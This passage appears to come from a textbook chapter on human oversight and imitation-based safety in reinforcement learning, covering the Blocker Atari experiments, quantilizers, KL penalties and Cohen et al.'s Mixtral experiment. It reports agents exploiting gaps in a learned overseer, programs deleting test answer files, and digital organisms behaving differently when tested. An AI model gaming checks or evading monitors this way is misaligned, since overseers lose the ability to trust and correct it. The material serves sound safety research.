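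The person watched an agent play slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each action the agent proposed and whether the person blocked it. Saunders and colleagues then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the person for the rest of training.

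| Game | Catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | About 1 in 10,000 frames, compared with 1 in 200 without oversight |

Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocked agents still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well.

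Penalties worked less well without blocking, and a comparison agent that received large penalties never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops getting examples of the penalty, and further training can change its network until it tries the zone again. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. A policy that is safe when training ends may therefore become unsafe if it keeps learning.

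Road Runner exposed a weakness in the Blocker. A player who dies at the right moment repeats the first level and can earn more points there than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. The Blocker failed to block this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples. The agent found this gap in its supervision by trial and error, much as the attackers found KataGo's weakness, although nobody had trained it to look for one.

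### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs for each observation, N is the number of example catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time. After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the beginning, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

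Human examples are hard to combine with human oversight because a learner that starts from good human behaviour causes fewer accidents, and so provides fewer examples for training an automatic overseer. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

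Their experiments also included only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. An overseer could not do this with a drug that causes harm six months later.

Researchers have since tried to automate more of the supervision, mainly for robots. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) argue that constant supervision limits how long and how widely people can train robots, because overseers get tired, react late and cost a lot. Their system, AutoSERL, uses a single demonstration to guide the robot and help it recover from failures. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared AutoSERL with their own method and with HIL-SERL, an earlier system in which an operator corrects the robot by hand. The five tasks included plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel.

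| Method | Training steps under human control | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

UniIntervene++ learns when to let the robot's own policy act, when to steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and when to run a task-specific program made of simple movements such as gripping and holding. At regular intervals, it runs the policy alone to test how well it performs. In one task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

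The higher success rate amounts to 18 more successes in 300 attempts, so the reduction in human control is more striking. But automated help still controlled the robot for about 55% of the training steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, success fell to zero in both tasks where they tried this. Much of the expertise an operator would have supplied during training evidently came from demonstrations and code prepared in advance. A person still had to be available to take over, mostly early in training, when the robot might do something unsafe. Lin and colleagues measured human control and success, not accidents, so their results show that supervision can take less effort but not that it prevents more harm.

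Kazantzidis and colleagues avoid real accidents by moving the mistakes into a learned simulator. A person drives a car in the simulator for a few minutes, occasionally crashing it on purpose, then compares pairs of short clips and reports whether either is unsafe. The system penalises unsafe behaviour more heavily than slow behaviour. In tests with real users, these safety reports could make the car drive more safely, though it sometimes performed worse. However, the simulator needs some records of real failures or carefully staged ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier, to learn what an accident looks like.

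### How optimisers exploit simulators and scores

Training in a simulator prevents accidents, but any flaw in the simulator can become a danger when the trained system is used. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolution exploiting such flaws. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. An aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that slow the cable. It had to stop the aircraft without overstressing the aircraft or its pilot.

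Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress and the solutions received a perfect score. On a real carrier, a force like that could have torn the aircraft apart.

Scoring can be flawed even without simulated physics. GenProg, which repairs programs by evolution, was used on a sorting program that sometimes failed. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the tests then gave every program a perfect score.

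GenProg started with code that people had written, but this did not prevent either exploit. Once the search could change the code freely, only the score mattered. Starting from human work reduces this risk only if something then keeps the system close to human behaviour, and researchers have worked out how much protection different limits provide.

### Choosing among the best human actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method that ranks the actions people might take by their score and picks at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

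Let π_H(a) be the probability that a person takes action a. A quantilizer discards the actions below the cut-off and scales up the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so its own probability Q(a) is never more than π_H(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_H(a) c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level, however badly the score measures what people want.

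Suppose one human action in 10,000 causes an accident, and q is 0.01. Out of a million human actions, 100 cause accidents, and the quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 with the highest scores. In the worst case, the score is so misleading that all 100 accident-causing actions are among those 10,000. The quantilizer then causes an accident 1% of the time. A program that always took the action with the highest score might cause one every time.

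The guarantee has conditions, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they have to choose repeatedly. Suppose an accident requires three unusual steps in a row, and people take each one 1% of the time. People complete all three about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step could take all three every time. If it ranks complete plans instead, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000, but this requires knowing how often people carry out each complete plan.

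The calculation also assumes that the score overlooks only harms. Suppose half of all human actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

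Carey also tried the method in three simulated tasks with deliberately imperfect scores. In one, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to hop forward without falling. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three tasks, because the reinforcement learners exploited the scores. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizers were clearly better only in the hopping task and somewhat worse in the other two. Quantilizers are limited by the number of recordings they learn from. Carey had 380 games of video pinball, so the best 1% was only about four games.

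*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two broader problems. It isn't clear where a trustworthy distribution of actions would come from, or how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q may keep improving measured performance while the risk grows, until the system suddenly fails. A developer under competitive pressure would have an obvious reason to keep lowering q.

### Why a KL penalty gives weaker protection

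AlphaStar, the Diplomacy programs and several driving policies used a KL penalty to stay close to human behaviour. This usually improved their performance, but it limits harm much less strictly than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become than it is in human behaviour. The KL measure used for language models limits only an average over all actions, so a policy can make one rare action far more likely if the rest of its behaviour stays close to human.

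The smallest KL cost of raising an event's probability from p to x is

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)]

With p at 1 in 10,000 and x at one half, the first term is about 4.26 and the second about −0.35, for a total of 3.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A KL limit of that size would therefore allow a 1-in-10,000 accident to happen half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can differ from human behaviour by more than that, 4.6 nats, yet it keeps the accident rate at or below 1%. To guarantee 1% with a KL limit alone, the limit would have to be about 0.036 nats, which would leave very little room to improve on human behaviour.

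Most systems penalise departing from human behaviour with a fixed weight β instead of setting a budget for it, and a large enough mistake in the reward can overcome any fixed penalty. With β at 0.1, for example, an accident that happens once in 10,000 times under human behaviour would happen half the time under the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty, if the reward overrates the accident by only 0.92.

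The penalty still rules out actions that people never take. But developers usually have only a model trained to predict what people do, rather than the true probabilities of human actions.

### When the model of people is wrong

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference between the model and the real person could remove most of the protection. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the model predicts a press once in 1,000 opportunities. That is an excellent prediction by ordinary standards, but it lets an agent press the button once in 1,000 opportunities without penalty, and more often for a modest penalty. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real person. Training on human data ensures that a model gives reasonable probabilities to what people do, but not that it rules out what they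 would never do.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a more careful model doesn't solve this, because a careful model should be unsure about new situations. For example, one theory about a person is that they will go on behaving as before. Another is that they will behave as before until some event that has never yet happened, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. All the data so far fit both theories equally well, so the only basis for giving the second less weight is that it is more complicated.

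In this mathematical setting, each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that takes 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of the weight. An agent that acts on the longer theory incurs a penalty of roughly 14 nats, mostly in its first few actions. After that, the longer theory explains what has happened better than the shorter one, so the model assigns a high probability to more of the same and the penalty for continuing is small. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly as data is added.

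Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats.

When the agent was allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats over a conversation, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence let the agent fit more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came at the start. After a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. That limit roughly corresponds to behaviour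 that occurs once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silent replies were at least as frequent.

They used budgets because a fixed penalty for each word piece had failed in their own attempts. Either the agent found a reward high enough to make the penalty irrelevant, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing.

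Cohen and colleagues accept that the mathematics describes an idealised predictor that nobody can build, and that the systems they tested were too weak to show the full problem. Their experiment included only seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little, so it shows how a penalty can fail but not how often penalties fail in practice. A developer could also fairly object that anyone who read a few of these conversations would have noticed the silence. Reading the output works well as a safeguard when mistakes are only annoying, but not when the first mistake is irreversible.

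Their proposed solution is to compare the agent with the most cautious of several plausible models. Suppose three models of a doctor give these probabilities:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Drug B | 28% | 39.9% | 35% | 28% |
| Drug C | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Because one plausible model rules out drug C, the agent may never use it. The lowest probabilities add up to 88%, and the reference policy asks a person for help the other 12% of the time. In theory, it asks less often as it learns. But nobody knows how to compute the full version, and a person has to be available to answer. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping an agent away from inhuman behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

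### Can people check the result?

If a mathematical limit can't be trusted completely, people have to inspect what the system does. According to the textbook, people are likely to accept a result more readily if it builds on a familiar solution. In the pandemic study, each evolved policy could be traced back to the teams whose work it used. Tracing shows where a policy's parts came from, but the policy may behave quite differently from the ones it was built from.

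In an extreme example from Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His software tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they encountered those inputs.

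Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The organisms' ancestry did not guarantee good behaviour, but it gave Ofria a baseline to measure them against. Experts' solutions could also serve as a baseline. People could run an evolved policy and the expert solutions it descends from on the same cases, then ask experts to review the cases where the recommendations differ most. That would take far less work than reviewing every case, but it would miss any mistake the policy shares with those solutions.

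Expert review can catch problems that a score misses. When Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, the results scored very highly on a standard geological measure. An expert immediately rejected them as chaotic piles of rock that no experienced person would consider a solution. A neural network that recommends 12 restrictions in each of 235 places is much harder to judge, because no single picture shows everything it might do.

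Familiarity could also make people less careful. A doctor may look closely at a strange recommendation but approve one that resembles normal practice, even if it contains a small, dangerous change. The pandemic study didn't include user tests, so it can't show how often this would happen.

### Copying human mistakes

All of these methods use human behaviour as the standard, so they preserve its faults. The quantilizer's guarantee limits accidents only relative to the human rate. If people cause an accident once in 100 actions instead of once in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one with every action and still meet the guarantee.

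Even careful overseers make mistakes. After the early Blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues found that they had mislabelled some of its 20,000 training examples. They corrected the labels in 20 minutes and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. *GAINS* (2026) assumes that people intervene inconsistently. Its learner estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action and favours actions whose bad outcomes are least bad, which reduced unsafe exploration in its tests.

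Random errors may partly cancel out across many examples, but a shared bias does not. Suppose a hospital's doctors tend to give one group of patients too little pain relief. A clone would learn to do the same, and a KL penalty would discourage later training from correcting it. A policy that learned from scratch would not start with this bias. But it could still acquire the bias if it trained against a surrogate model built from the same hospital's records, because those records contain little evidence of how the undertreated patients would have done with more pain relief.
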